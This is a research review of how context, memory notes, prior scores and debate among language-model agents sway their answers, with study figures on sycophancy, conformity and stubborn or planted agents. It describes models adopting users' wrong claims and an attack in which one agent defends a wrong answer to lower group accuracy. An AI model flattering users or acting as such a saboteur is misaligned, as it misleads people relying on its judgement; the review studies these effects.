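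## What removing earlier conversation restores

Once a discussion has swayed a model, an organiser can either tell the model to disregard what it read or delete the text from its context. In experiments that compare the two directly on language models, deletion works far better, but it also removes anything useful the text contained.

### Withdrawing a wrong claim

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) studies how models respond when a single user presses a wrong answer and then withdraws it. Seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters each answered 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This gives 14 model-benchmark pairs.

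One TruthfulQA question is who objectively makes the best burgers. With no earlier conversation, Qwen2.5 1.5B correctly chose the option that people disagree. In another run, the user wrote three messages, saying that the answer might be McDonald's, that they were pretty sure of it, and that it was definitely right, and the model answered each one. The user next suggested ignoring this preference. When the user finally asked the model to reset the conversation and answer from factual knowledge only, it chose McDonald's.

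The study's main measure is the probability that the model gives the user's wrong answer after the withdrawal, minus the probability that it gives that answer in a clean context. The subtraction accounts for the model's tendency to give some wrong answers even without pressure. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 1.5B gave the user's answer an average probability of 0.17 in a clean context, 0.90 after the pressure and 0.67 after the withdrawal, a gap of 0.50. Across all 14 pairs, the average gap was 0.30, and the models still chose the user's wrong answer 41% of the time.

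Shnaidman then compared other ways of undoing the pressure:

| What happens after the pressure | Earlier conversation | Pairs restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a reset | Kept | 2 |
| The user says the claim was wrong | Kept | 2 |
| A system instruction says to ignore unsupported claims | Kept | 2 |
| The user asks the model to check the facts first | Kept | 3 |
| A neutral summary | Replaced | 11 |
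| A reconstruction of the facts | Replaced | 12 |
| Full removal | Deleted | 14 |

A pair counts as restored only if the model's average behaviour is very close to its clean behaviour. For example, its accuracy can be at most one percentage point lower.

Full removal is almost guaranteed to pass this test, because in one version it leaves exactly the prompt the model reads in the clean condition. It is more informative that the instructions failed, because each one told the model in some way not to rely on the user's claim.

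The strict test somewhat understates how well the instructions worked. After an ordinary reset, four of the seven models ended within 0.06 of their clean probability on TruthfulQA, but every model kept a gap of at least 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions. This fits the earlier finding that models are easiest to sway where they are least accurate.

An equally long neutral conversation left almost no gap, so the length of the conversation does not explain it. The models' own replies might explain part of it, since they stayed in the context along with the user's messages and Shnaidman did not separate the two. The result therefore applies less directly to a sixth code reviewer than to the original five, who would still have their own "safe" verdicts in context if someone told them to start again.

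### How much has to go

The summary and the reconstruction did well partly because they were fixed texts that contained little information and singled out no answer. The summary said that the conversation had involved a factual question, that some options had come up, and that no user claim counted as verified evidence. The reconstruction gave the question and options, and said that the conversation had supplied no verified evidence. Since neither passed on the wrong answer, the few failures may come from small effects of wording rather than leftover pressure. These results suggest that a newcomer can safely learn that a discussion took place, but they don't show that a summary of what people said would be safe.

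Removing only the most forceful messages narrowed the gap but did not close it. In five pairs with large gaps, the average gap was 0.46 with the full conversation, 0.41 without the strongest message, and 0.28 with only the mildest message left, which said that the answer "might be" the wrong one. The gap reached zero only when all three messages were removed. An organiser who cuts the most insistent comments from a code review but leaves the polite ones may leave much of the contamination in place.

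How a text mentions an answer also matters. Shnaidman replaced the pressure with a single sentence about the wrong answer, followed by the same request to reset:

| What the earlier text contained | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Three messages pressing the wrong answer | 0.30 |
| A remark that some people mention the answer | 0.17 |
| A statement that the answer is unsupported or incorrect | 0.07 |
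| A quoted claim from an earlier user, marked as not evidence | 0.05 |

Even a statement that an answer was wrong made the models slightly more likely to choose it. If a briefing has to include a disputed claim, quoting it and marking it as unverified seems to do the least harm.

### When the conversation contained evidence

Adding evidence worked better than any instruction. When Shnaidman kept the whole conversation and added a block of trusted evidence, average accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 36.8% after an ordinary reset. The share of answers that matched the user's wrong claim fell from 41.2% to 4.3%.

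This is also far better than deleting the conversation, which gave accuracies between 27% and 70% in the 11 pairs for which the paper reports them. Deletion returns a model to the answer it would have given alone, which was often wrong for these models, while evidence can improve on that answer.

The comparison makes evidence look more effective than it would usually be, because Shnaidman built the evidence block from the benchmarks' answer keys. This gave the models something close to the answer, which an organiser can rarely do. No condition combined the evidence with an empty context, so the experiment doesn't show whether the earlier pressure still did some harm when the evidence was present.

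Suppose one of the insistent code reviewers had run the login code and posted the log. Deleting the whole discussion would restore the sixth reviewer's independence but lose the log. Passing on the log without the comments would keep both. The organiser would have to pass on the output itself, or a test that the sixth reviewer can rerun, because a comment that "the tests pass" is only another claim.

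A newcomer can also miss how the parts of a piece of work depend on each other. In the programming study *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026), models revised work produced in a conversation, where one change could require others. GPT-5.4 mini completed 90.7% of the revisions when it saw only the finished work, 92.7% when it saw only the conversation, and 93.0% with both. For Qwen3.5 122B, the figures were 81.7%, 86.7% and 90.3%. The benchmark's design favours the conversation, which contains information about these dependencies. A code reviewer who sees only the change could similarly miss a requirement that someone explained earlier.

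Removing earlier conversation can also lead models to repeat mistakes. *A-ProS* (2026) describes a system in which models write programs and revise them after learning how they failed. For GPT-5 paired with a DeepSeek model, keeping the conversation reduced the share of revisions that failed in the same way as the previous attempt from 41.8% to 11.8%. A fresh instance may therefore be a poor choice to continue work on a solution, even if it can judge the solution well.

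### Reviewing work in a fresh session

Song's *Cross-Context Review* tests ordinary review, in which nobody argues for a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python functions, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each of the 30 then received five planted errors, for 150 in all. The same model reviewed the work under four conditions. The last column, F1, combines the other two measures into one score.

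| Where the review took place | Findings that matched a planted error | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat only the second review in the original session (p = 0.004). Its lead over a single review in that session could easily be chance (p = 0.26), and its lead over a fresh session with the original request fell just short of significance (p = 0.057).

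The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage over all three alternatives, based on the first of three runs. Song later found that 92% of the findings in one run of the single same-session review appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Nobody could confirm that these findings were unedited model output, so the corrected version leaves that run out. Including it would make all three advantages significant, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether the run is counted.

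Even the remaining result is harder to interpret because the reviews were in different languages. The original session's reviews were in Korean, like the answer key, while the fresh sessions' reviews were in English. English may have helped the model find errors, but it may also have made its findings harder to match to the key.

The comparison that held up in Song's experiment still applies to late entry, because the five code reviewers have already looked at the change once and the organiser has to decide whether to ask them again or ask someone new. In the experiment, the second review in the original session was done with the first still in context, and a smaller share of its findings were real errors than in a fresh session.

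Some of the benefit may come from no longer presenting the work as the model's own, rather than from removing the earlier conversation. Song cites Tsui (2026), who found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output but correct the same errors in text presented as someone else's. A fresh reviewer would have this advantage as long as the prompt does not describe the work as the model's own.

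### Earlier scores and labels

A reviewer who sees none of the discussion may still learn how it ended. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from values below the pass mark of 4, so it carried no information about the text.

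Seven of the eight models assigned lower scores when given these details. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 0.71, which lowered the share of texts it accepted by 22 percentage points. The effect was close to zero for two Llama models and averaged 0.05 points on code review tasks. The attempt number appeared only alongside the score, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the score itself.

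The same happened with labels in a company's system for checking marketing messages. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 messages that an older model had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them when it did not see the old label, but only 11.3% when it did. On 219 messages that the older model had labelled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label instead lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

Warning the model to disregard the earlier result did not always work. On those 219 messages, the warning removed the average loss of accuracy. On the 222 mislabelled ones, the old label still lowered the correction rate from 29.7% to 22.5%. In a scoring test with one text, the shift was about as large with the warning (0.46 points) as without it (0.43 points).

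The scoring experiment used only failing scores, so it doesn't show that a high score would raise later ones. The label experiments are more like the code review, where a line such as "approved by five reviewers" could make a sixth reviewer less likely to notice that the approval was a mistake.

### Memory carried into a new session

Many AI products save notes from past conversations and add them to new ones, so a session can look empty to its user when it isn't. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (*Recalling Too Well*, 2026) tested three commercial memory systems with generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken view. They then asked a related question and counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the answer the user's view favoured. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 on moral questions.

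| What GPT-5.2 had in context | Switched to the user's side |
|---|---|
| The question only, asked again | 1.0% |
| The whole conversation | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% |

Mem0's notes averaged about 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per conversation, yet they did far more harm than the full conversation. They tended to record the user's opinion without the assistant's objections. The Mem0 result was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the mistaken view or criticised it. On science questions the effect was much smaller, with rates of 1.1% for the full conversation and at most 3.7% for notes.

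Accurate notes had a similarly strong effect in the other direction. When the user had been right, Mem0's notes led GPT-5.2 to correct its answers to about 87% of the moral questions it had first got wrong, though there were few such questions.

When the user admitted the mistake, the Mem0 rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%, and the rate for the whole conversation fell from 5.3% to 0.9%. This seems to conflict with Shnaidman's finding that retractions rarely restore clean behaviour, but the assistant in these conversations had argued against the mistake, whereas Shnaidman's models had often adopted the user's mistake before the user withdrew it. GPT-5.2 is also much stronger than Shnaidman's models.

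Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found a similar pattern with real conversations. They collected two weeks of chats from 38 students and gave models ten personal dilemmas adapted from an online forum whose readers had judged the asker to be in the wrong. They measured how often the advice suggested no fault on the asker's part. With a memory profile of the student in context, this rate rose by about 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 mini. The full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points.

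The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may account for part of the difference. The pattern did not hold for Llama 4 Scout, which changed more with the full conversations than with profiles, or for GPT-5.1, which did not change significantly with either.

These studies concern users' views, not a group's verdict, but a verdict can reach a new reviewer in the same way through the memory files that most Claude Code subagents load. If the coordinating instance has written in those files that the login change is safe, the sixth reviewer will read that verdict before it reads the code. An organiser who wants a blind judgement therefore has to check the files too.

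### How to brief a newcomer

A short account of a discussion can be less harmful than notes. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with prose summaries of roughly similar length that covered what both the user and the assistant had said. GPT-5.2's rate of switching on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. Keeping the notes and adding a warning that they might contain misconceptions lowered the rate only to 26.5%.

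The summaries did not lose useful information either. On a separate test of facts from long conversations, accuracy was 75.7% with summaries, 73.6% with the original notes and 72.6% with the warning. In another comparison, the length of the summary had little effect on how often models switched, so its content seems to matter more than its length.

Even so, 12.8% is about twice the rate for the whole conversation and far above the rate for the question alone. A summary that covers both sides briefs a fresh instance better than a list of claims does, but the instance's judgement is no longer blind.

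A good briefing for the sixth code reviewer would contain the change, the requirements, the raw test results and the best argument on each side, without the final count. The organiser also has to decide who writes it. If the captured group writes it, they may leave out the doubts that three members started with. A separate instance would have to read the whole discussion and could be swayed by it. The organiser can avoid much of this problem by taking each side's argument from the reviewers' first comments.

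### What developers recommend

Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) suggests asking for a reviewer that cannot see the earlier discussion for an unbiased check, such as before committing a change. Its rationale is that a fresh reviewer doesn't inherit the main conversation's assumptions or blind spots, but it gives no measurements. It advises against subagents for small tasks and for steps that depend on the full output of earlier ones.

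Anthropic's best-practices guide similarly recommends clearing the context after two failed corrections and writing a new prompt that includes what the user has learned. The guide draws on the experience of the company's own teams and other users, and gives no figures for its claim that a clean session with a better prompt "almost always outperforms" a long one full of corrections. The new prompt is also a briefing, and may avoid some of the repeated mistakes seen in *A-ProS*.

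OpenAI's *Best practices* for its coding tool, Codex, puts more weight on continuity. It says that staying in one thread is often better for work on a single problem because this "preserves the reasoning trail", but offers no measurements for this either. It also recommends reviewing changes before accepting them, which Codex has a command for, but does not specifically advise hiding the earlier conversation from the reviewer.

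The two companies' advice is mostly compatible, because continuing a task and judging the result are different jobs. UT Austin course slides recommend giving a new session only the change to review, but warn that the new context is "not automatically smarter".

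## How debating groups of language models reach agreement

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the peers' answers in advance. In a live debate the peers can change their answers too, so one agent's mistake may spread through the group or disappear. Live debates among small models usually end in agreement, most often on the answer the majority gave at the start. The result is rarely much more accurate than a vote on those first answers.

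### The standard procedure

Most debate experiments follow a procedure that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, set it out step by step:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning. This is round 0.
2. In each later round, every agent reads the question, its own last response and the other agents' last responses. The prompt asks it to use their reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer.
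3. After a fixed number of rounds, the majority answer becomes the group's answer.

All agents update at the same time, so none sees another's new answer until the next round. With *N* agents and *T* rounds of debate, the procedure takes *N*(*T* + 1) model calls. Together, the agents read *N*² responses in each round, which is 9 for three agents and 36 for six.

The models give their round 0 answers without seeing each other's. An organiser could count these answers and skip the debate, which would take a third of the model calls that a two-round debate needs.

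### What later rounds do to a group

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) reports debates between three copies of the same model, for each of three open models with 8 to 10 billion parameters. In a control condition called reflection, the agents answered the same questions for the same number of rounds but saw only their own earlier responses. When the copies disagreed at the start, 94% to 99% of debating groups were unanimous by round twelve, compared with about 36% under reflection.

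When a group split two to one and became unanimous within three rounds, it settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. In the other 17% to 27%, the group abandoned its first majority, as happens in the code review, where two insistent reviewers persuade the other three. A safeguard that restores the first majority's answer would change the outcome only in this minority of cases.

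The original majority was also the most common source of unanimous wrong answers. A fresh copy might well repeat such a mistake.

Agreement after a debate is also weak evidence. On the questions they initially disagreed on, three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent agents after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. These figures use the formula Kohli applied to panels of judges.

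Much of the peers' influence takes effect before an agent starts to write. Batra and colleagues took cases in which an agent had changed its answer during a debate, and made it answer immediately after reading its peers' messages. The agent already gave its new answer in 49% to 65% of these cases, compared with 13% to 35% under reflection. The reasoning an agent writes after switching may therefore only elaborate a choice it has already made. A newcomer who reads the code review transcript should not count the explanations from the three agents that switched as three more arguments for merging.

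Fadel and colleagues found a similar loss of diversity in larger groups. They had 25 agents with different roles discuss a contested question, such as immigration, for ten rounds, starting with equal numbers on each side. In 98 of 108 runs, the group's opinions ended up less varied than those of the same agents working alone. The groups lost 70% to 86% of their variance on average, depending on who could read whom, compared with 44% for the solo agents. Nearly all of the solo agents' loss happened by the second round.

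The groups moved toward stronger opinions rather than a compromise. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is the strongest opinion, average strength rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in groups and fell to 0.60 in solo runs. In 53 group runs, every agent that still held an opinion ended on the same side.

Human groups seem to settle more slowly than model groups. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human text chats with discussions among groups of three model instances. Each group had to decide which cards to turn over to test a logical rule. Human groups took 28 turns on average, while different types of model group averaged from 5 to 13. Models followed the majority more closely than humans did, and they often didn't mention a card that only one of them had chosen.

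When exactly one model started with the right answer, the group's final score was below that model's initial score in 46% to 51% of runs, and slower agreement did not prevent this. It happened at least as often in human groups that started with exactly one correct member, though there were fewer than 100 such groups.

### Newer models that kept their answers

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) reports much more stable positions. Committees of two or three models debated 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Some committees used copies of one GPT-5.6 model, some used different GPT-5.6 models, and others combined GPT-5.6 with two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. After the debate, 92% to 97% of members' choices were unchanged.

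Part of the difference comes from how the studies count. Qian includes members who agreed from the start and had no reason to change, while Batra and colleagues' figures for unanimity cover only groups that disagreed. If a three-member group splits two to one and then becomes unanimous on the majority's answer, only one member has changed. Suppose that a share *d* of all groups starts this way and every one of them converges. The share of unchanged answers is then

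1 − *d*/3

which is between 92% and 97% if *d* is between roughly 10% and 23%. High stability across all members is therefore compatible with complete convergence wherever there was disagreement.

Counting votes does not fully explain how these groups reach agreement. Qian privately instructed one member of some two-member committees to oppose the other's central conclusion. The other member then changed its choice in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. Opposition made members state disagreement much more often but barely affected their answers.

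Qian's models are newer and stronger than those in the other two studies, and they reasoned before answering. Each member also replied to one message at a time, whereas some of Fadel and colleagues' agents faced 24 opposing texts in a round. The kind of question explains less of the difference, since both studies used contested issues with no correct answer. But Fadel and colleagues assigned opinions to their agents, and the agents may have drifted back towards the model's own leaning, while Qian's members defended answers they had chosen. No study has changed these features one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

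If newer models rarely give up an answer they have stated, a group of them may be harder to capture, but once captured, it may also be harder for a late entrant to win back.

### Changes that would have happened anyway

An agent that changes its answer during a debate might have changed it anyway. Hao and colleagues had five GPT-4o agents answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions, and looked at about 1,000 on which the agents disagreed. When asked to reconsider without any information about their peers, the agents changed 37% of their answers. The figure was 47% when they saw their peers' answers and 51% when they also saw their peers' reasoning.

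When agents had kept an answer after reconsidering it alone, they changed to a peer's answer 29% of the time once they saw what their peers had chosen. Of these 960 changes, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Counting every switch as conformity would greatly overstate the peers' influence.

The rate of spontaneous change depends on the model and the prompt. On the same benchmark, it was 12% for a DeepSeek model and 74% for a Qwen model. In a separate test on science questions, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when told to answer again and 17% when told to reconsider. An experiment on late entry would therefore need a control group that is told to reconsider at the same point and in the same words, but without a newcomer. Otherwise, researchers would attribute spontaneous changes to the newcomer.

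### Debate or a vote on the first answers

Debate can improve individual answers without making the majority more accurate than it would be if each agent reconsidered alone. On the questions that divided Hao and colleagues' agents, individual accuracy rose from 37% at the start to 42% after reconsidering alone and 46% after full debate. Across all 4,900 questions, however, the majority was right 77.35% of the time with either method, compared with 76.22% for a vote on the first answers. Compared with reconsidering alone, full debate corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong, while using 57% more tokens.

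Batra and colleagues found that debate was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the first answers for two models. For the third, the difference was 0.5 points and statistically unclear. Debate used four times as many calls as the vote. Reflection used the same number of calls as debate, and debate was clearly more accurate than reflection only for the Llama model, whose accuracy fell when it reflected alone.

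Debate also produced more unanimous wrong answers than reflection did, by 3.1 to 7.4 points. An organiser who brings in a fresh instance only when the group disagrees would miss these cases.

Wynn and colleagues tested ten groups of three models, each made up of copies of one model or a mixture, using GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On commonsense questions, all ten groups did worse after two rounds of debate than with a vote on their first answers, although some differences were under one percentage point. On MMLU, seven did worse, and accuracy in one group made up of the two weaker models fell from 40% to 28%. On school mathematics, six groups did better after debate.

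Debate sometimes outperforms voting. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared a debate among three agents with a vote over five independent answers. Averaged over seven text datasets, debate scored 0.5 to 1.3 points higher for four of five models and slightly lower for the fifth. Debate used many more tokens, so part of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

*Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy and cost for Qwen3 8B. Each accuracy figure is an average over four datasets. The last two rows show remedies discussed below.

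| Method | Mathematics | Tokens per question | Other questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without debate | 65.2% | 4,500 | 68.2% | 3,000 |
| Vote over 16 independent answers | 66.6% | 23,700 | 66.9% | 11,900 |
| Standard debate | 65.3% | 33,500 | 65.5% | 24,300 |
| Debate that masks some earlier responses | 65.1% | 21,900 | 67.7% | 14,000 |
| Debate with a trained choice of peers | 72.3% | 10,900 | 73.7% | 7,600 |

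The vote over 16 answers beat standard debate on both kinds of question and used fewer tokens. But one of the mathematics datasets has only 30 problems, so differences of about a point on it mean little.

Li and colleagues also examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65 of them, the agents had reinforced each other's mistaken assumptions. In another 17, an agent gave the right answer during the debate, but the final step did not select it. A fresh instance that compares the proposed answers might find the right one in some of those 17. It is less likely to help with the 65, since a copy of the same model may start from the same assumptions.

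### More rounds or more agents

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of rounds and the number of agents separately, using an older Llama model and questions that require several steps of reasoning. With three agents, accuracy tended to fall slightly as discussion increased from one round to ten, though it jumped at ten rounds. With three rounds, accuracy tended to rise slightly as the number of agents increased from one to ten.

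Li and colleagues found the same tendency. Extra rounds left accuracy flat or slightly lower. Increasing the number of agents from two to six raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6% on mathematics problems and from 66.6% to 70.2% on problems with images. These gains are small for tests of 500 questions, where chance alone can move a score by about two points. They were also uneven, since four agents did no better than two on the mathematics problems.

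An extra agent adds another independent first answer, while an extra round mostly has agents reread answers they have already seen. This would explain the pattern, and it suggests that some of the benefit of a fresh instance would come just from counting one more answer. These experiments do not test late entry, because the extra agents took part from the start.

Asking agents to answer independently before they discuss seems to help by itself. In Kaesberg and colleagues' usual set-up, agents speak in turn, so later agents have read what earlier ones wrote. Having every agent draft an answer first improved results by up to 3.3%. A second method, which also restricted what agents could say to one another, improved results by up to 7.4%.

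### Remedies that keep the same agents

If too much contact causes the problem, an organiser can limit which responses each agent reads. Wu and colleagues trained a small controller to do this after each round. It measures how similar the agents' responses are, not whether they are right, then sets which peers each agent will read next and how random that agent's next answer should be. They trained the controller by rewarding it when the group's final answer was correct.

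This gave the best results in the table and used about a third of the resources of standard debate. Cutting all contact between agents did worse than letting the controller choose, so some of what they exchanged was useful. Unlike the voting methods, though, the controller needed training on questions with known answers. Wu and colleagues also report gains over standard debate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 49% to 63% in mathematics, but give no figures for a simple vote with that model.

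Another approach hides some earlier responses. The version in the table decides which to keep using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. It cut the cost of debate by more than a third but was no more accurate than a majority vote. A likely reason is that a fluent response can have low perplexity and still be wrong.

Fadel and colleagues tried three changes to what agents read and write:

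- Each agent writes a private reply as well as a public one, and the prompt tells it to lean on its own view.
- The prompt merges and groups arguments by side, as described earlier, and an agent changes its position only if they move it in the same direction whichever side comes first.
- Each agent starts from the concerns of its assigned role, and the prompt rules out agreement as a reason.

Without these changes, the group's variance halved after 2.8 rounds on average. With them, the variance of the public replies took 3.6 to 4.0 rounds to halve. Fadel and colleagues conclude that the changes mostly delay the loss, but the second also reduced the number of runs that ended with everyone on one side from 53 to 5. Even so, variance still halved by round ten in 91 of 108 runs. The second change's effect may be somewhat overstated, because the model that scored opinions also helped decide when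 an agent's position could change.

Giving the agents better information about one another may not be enough either. In Tak and colleagues' experiments, the groups' results improved modestly when a facilitator revealed everyone's first answer. They also improved modestly when a facilitator told the agents how good each member's current answer was, which no organiser could normally know.

An organiser can also change how the final answer is chosen without changing the debate. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three different models debated 1,754 questions. After two rounds, they still split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of these, about one in four. Always choosing correctly between the two sides would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

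He and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise these cases from the debate log. The classifier uses signs such as whether the lone model kept its position and offered new arguments, along with GPT-4o's ratings of each side's reasoning. When it overturned a majority, it was right 81% of the time. That figure is probably a little high, because the researchers tuned the threshold for overturning a majority separately on each dataset.

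They also gave the debate logs to a language model and let it overrule the majority. The results were worse than when the majority's answer stood. This is the closest arrangement in these studies to a fresh instance that reads the whole transcript and has the final say.

A fresh instance that has not read the debate might do better, but one answer would rarely justify an override. Suppose that the majority is right whenever the lone model is wrong, and that a blind judgement is right 70% of the time, independently of the debaters. If it sides with the lone model, the chance that the lone model is right rises from 26% to

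(175 × 0.7) / (175 × 0.7 + 511 × 0.3) ≈ 44%

which still favours the majority. A second blind judgement on the same side would raise it to 65%. Copies of a model that took part in the debate would need more votes than this, because their mistakes are not independent of its own.

### Agents that enter partway through

None of these experiments adds an agent to a debate already under way or replaces an agent with a fresh copy. In Tak and colleagues' study, agents could leave early but were not replaced. The debate studies therefore give only indirect evidence about how many new agents a group would need and when to add them.

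Hao and colleagues provide the closest evidence on how many correct newcomers a group would need. In one test, they used the known answers to construct the responses of an agent's four peers. The agent was right 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, 14% when one was, 61% when two were and 89% when three were. One correct newcomer facing three peers who agree on a wrong answer would therefore persuade few of the others, while two correct newcomers might persuade many. Both newcomers are less likely to be right if they share the group's weights.

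Fadel and colleagues' groups had typically lost half their variance by the third round, so a newcomer that waited for clear positions to form could easily arrive after most of the disagreement had gone. The members of Qian's groups changed so little that delaying a newcomer by a few rounds might make no difference.

Batra and colleagues' set-up could test this directly. The researchers would replace one agent with a fresh copy after the first round in some twelve-round debates and after the sixth in others, giving the copy only the question. Debates with no replacement would show how much the group changes by itself.

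## Stubborn and persuasive agents in groups of language models

In most of the debates above, every agent could change its answer. Other experiments add agents that never change theirs, like the two insistent reviewers in the code example. Such agents can convert a whole population to their answer or lower a group's accuracy, but the number needed varies greatly.

### The naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) uses the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. At each step, two randomly selected agents choose a name from a list without seeing each other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent's prompt lists its last few interactions, usually five, but doesn't mention a wider population. The agents therefore have a reason to match their current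 partner but no reason to seek general agreement.

With three of the four models tested, groups of 24 agents choosing from ten names still reached general agreement on one name within 15 rounds.

To test how firmly a group holds its convention, the researchers cut the list to two names and filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one of them. They then introduced agents that always used the other name. The whole population switched when there were enough of these stubborn agents, and settled into a mixture of the two names when there were fewer.

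The number needed depended on the model and on which name the population already used. Populations that start with empty memories tend to settle on one name of a pair (the favoured name), even when single agents choose each name about equally often.

| Model | Stubborn agents needed to replace the favoured name | Stubborn agents needed to replace the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
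| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |

Flint Ashery and colleagues give the range as 2% to 67%. That range excludes Llama 3.1, whose populations abandoned the less favoured name without any stubborn agents. The figures come from ten runs per condition, or three for Llama 3, and for most models the population had only 30 rounds to switch. A smaller group of stubborn agents might have succeeded with more time.

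In a 2018 experiment, Centola and colleagues had people play a similar game and found a threshold of about 25%. Theoretical models predict thresholds between 10% and 40%, and estimates from real societies range from 0.3% for some changes in language to 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership. Human thresholds also vary between populations. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), Andreoni and colleagues showed in 2021 that measurable features of a population predict its tipping point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21% is close to the human figure, but the spread among the other language models suggests this is a coincidence.

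### Why there is no single threshold

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, September 2026), a follow-up, tested four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and used a mathematical model to extend the results to large populations. In small populations, the share of stubborn agents needed could vary substantially from run to run, because chance events in a few interactions affected the whole group. As the population grew, the share rose or fell, depending on the model and the names, and then levelled off. A percentage measured in a large population is therefore a poor guide to the share needed in a group of five.

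The choice of names mattered even more. In DeepSeek populations, 3% of agents being stubborn was enough to replace one name with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For a different pair, the thresholds were 21% and 29%. Some changes happened with no stubborn agents, while others were impossible however many there were. The threshold depends on how the model treats the two names, so a group that resists one alternative may give way easily to another.

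The threshold also depends on who interacts with whom. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents that interacted only with their neighbours in a network, using choice probabilities recorded from four models. In the network with the most unevenly distributed connections, the median threshold was 3% when the stubborn agents had the most connections, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest. In the code review, every agent reads every other agent, so position makes no difference. In a system where one coordinating agent writes to all the others, a stubborn coordinator could probably do far more harm than a stubborn reviewer, and a dissenting newcomer might achieve more by reaching the coordinator.

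### What the game says about uncommitted members

None of these three studies adds uncommitted members to a population, but the 2025 study shows how an agent with almost nothing in its memory behaves. After a single interaction, Llama 3.1 70B chose the name its partner had just used in 95% to nearly 100% of cases, whether or not their choices had matched. A newcomer would therefore tend to adopt the name its first partner used, which is most likely to be the most common one. The untrained fish similarly joined whichever side was more numerous around them.

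A threshold also means that newcomers can protect a group's convention, whereas in the voter model extra persuadable members only delayed the outcome. If the threshold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 21%, five stubborn agents could overturn the convention in a population of 24 but not in one of 30, so adding six agents in time would preserve it. The protection would probably be weaker in practice, because newcomers with empty memories are easier to win over than agents that remember five successes with the old name.

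These results are about conventions, which have no true answer. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) gives the example of the Spanish word for "only", which writers have spelled both "solo" and "sólo" over the past two centuries. Either spelling works as long as others use it. An agent in the naming game earns more points by switching to a name its partners have started using, so switching isn't a mistake. A code reviewer gains nothing by matching a wrong verdict, and can check the code. The stubborn agents in the game also give no reasons. Two insistent reviewers out of five make up 40% of the group, which is above the human threshold, but that alone doesn't predict that they will win.

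### One agent defending a wrong answer

Debates on factual questions resemble the code review more closely. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, an early study, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) had three agents debate for three rounds, with one assigned a wrong answer to defend throughout. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. The group's accuracy fell by 10% to almost 40%, depending on the model and the questions.

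The planted agent does some of this damage just by casting a wrong vote. Comparing the group's first and last votes separates this from persuasion, because the wrong vote counts in both:

| Model | Change in accuracy from first to last vote, across the four sets of questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 points lower to 9 points higher |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 9 to 17 points lower |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 9 to 23 points lower |
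| Llama 3 8B | 12 to 25 points lower |
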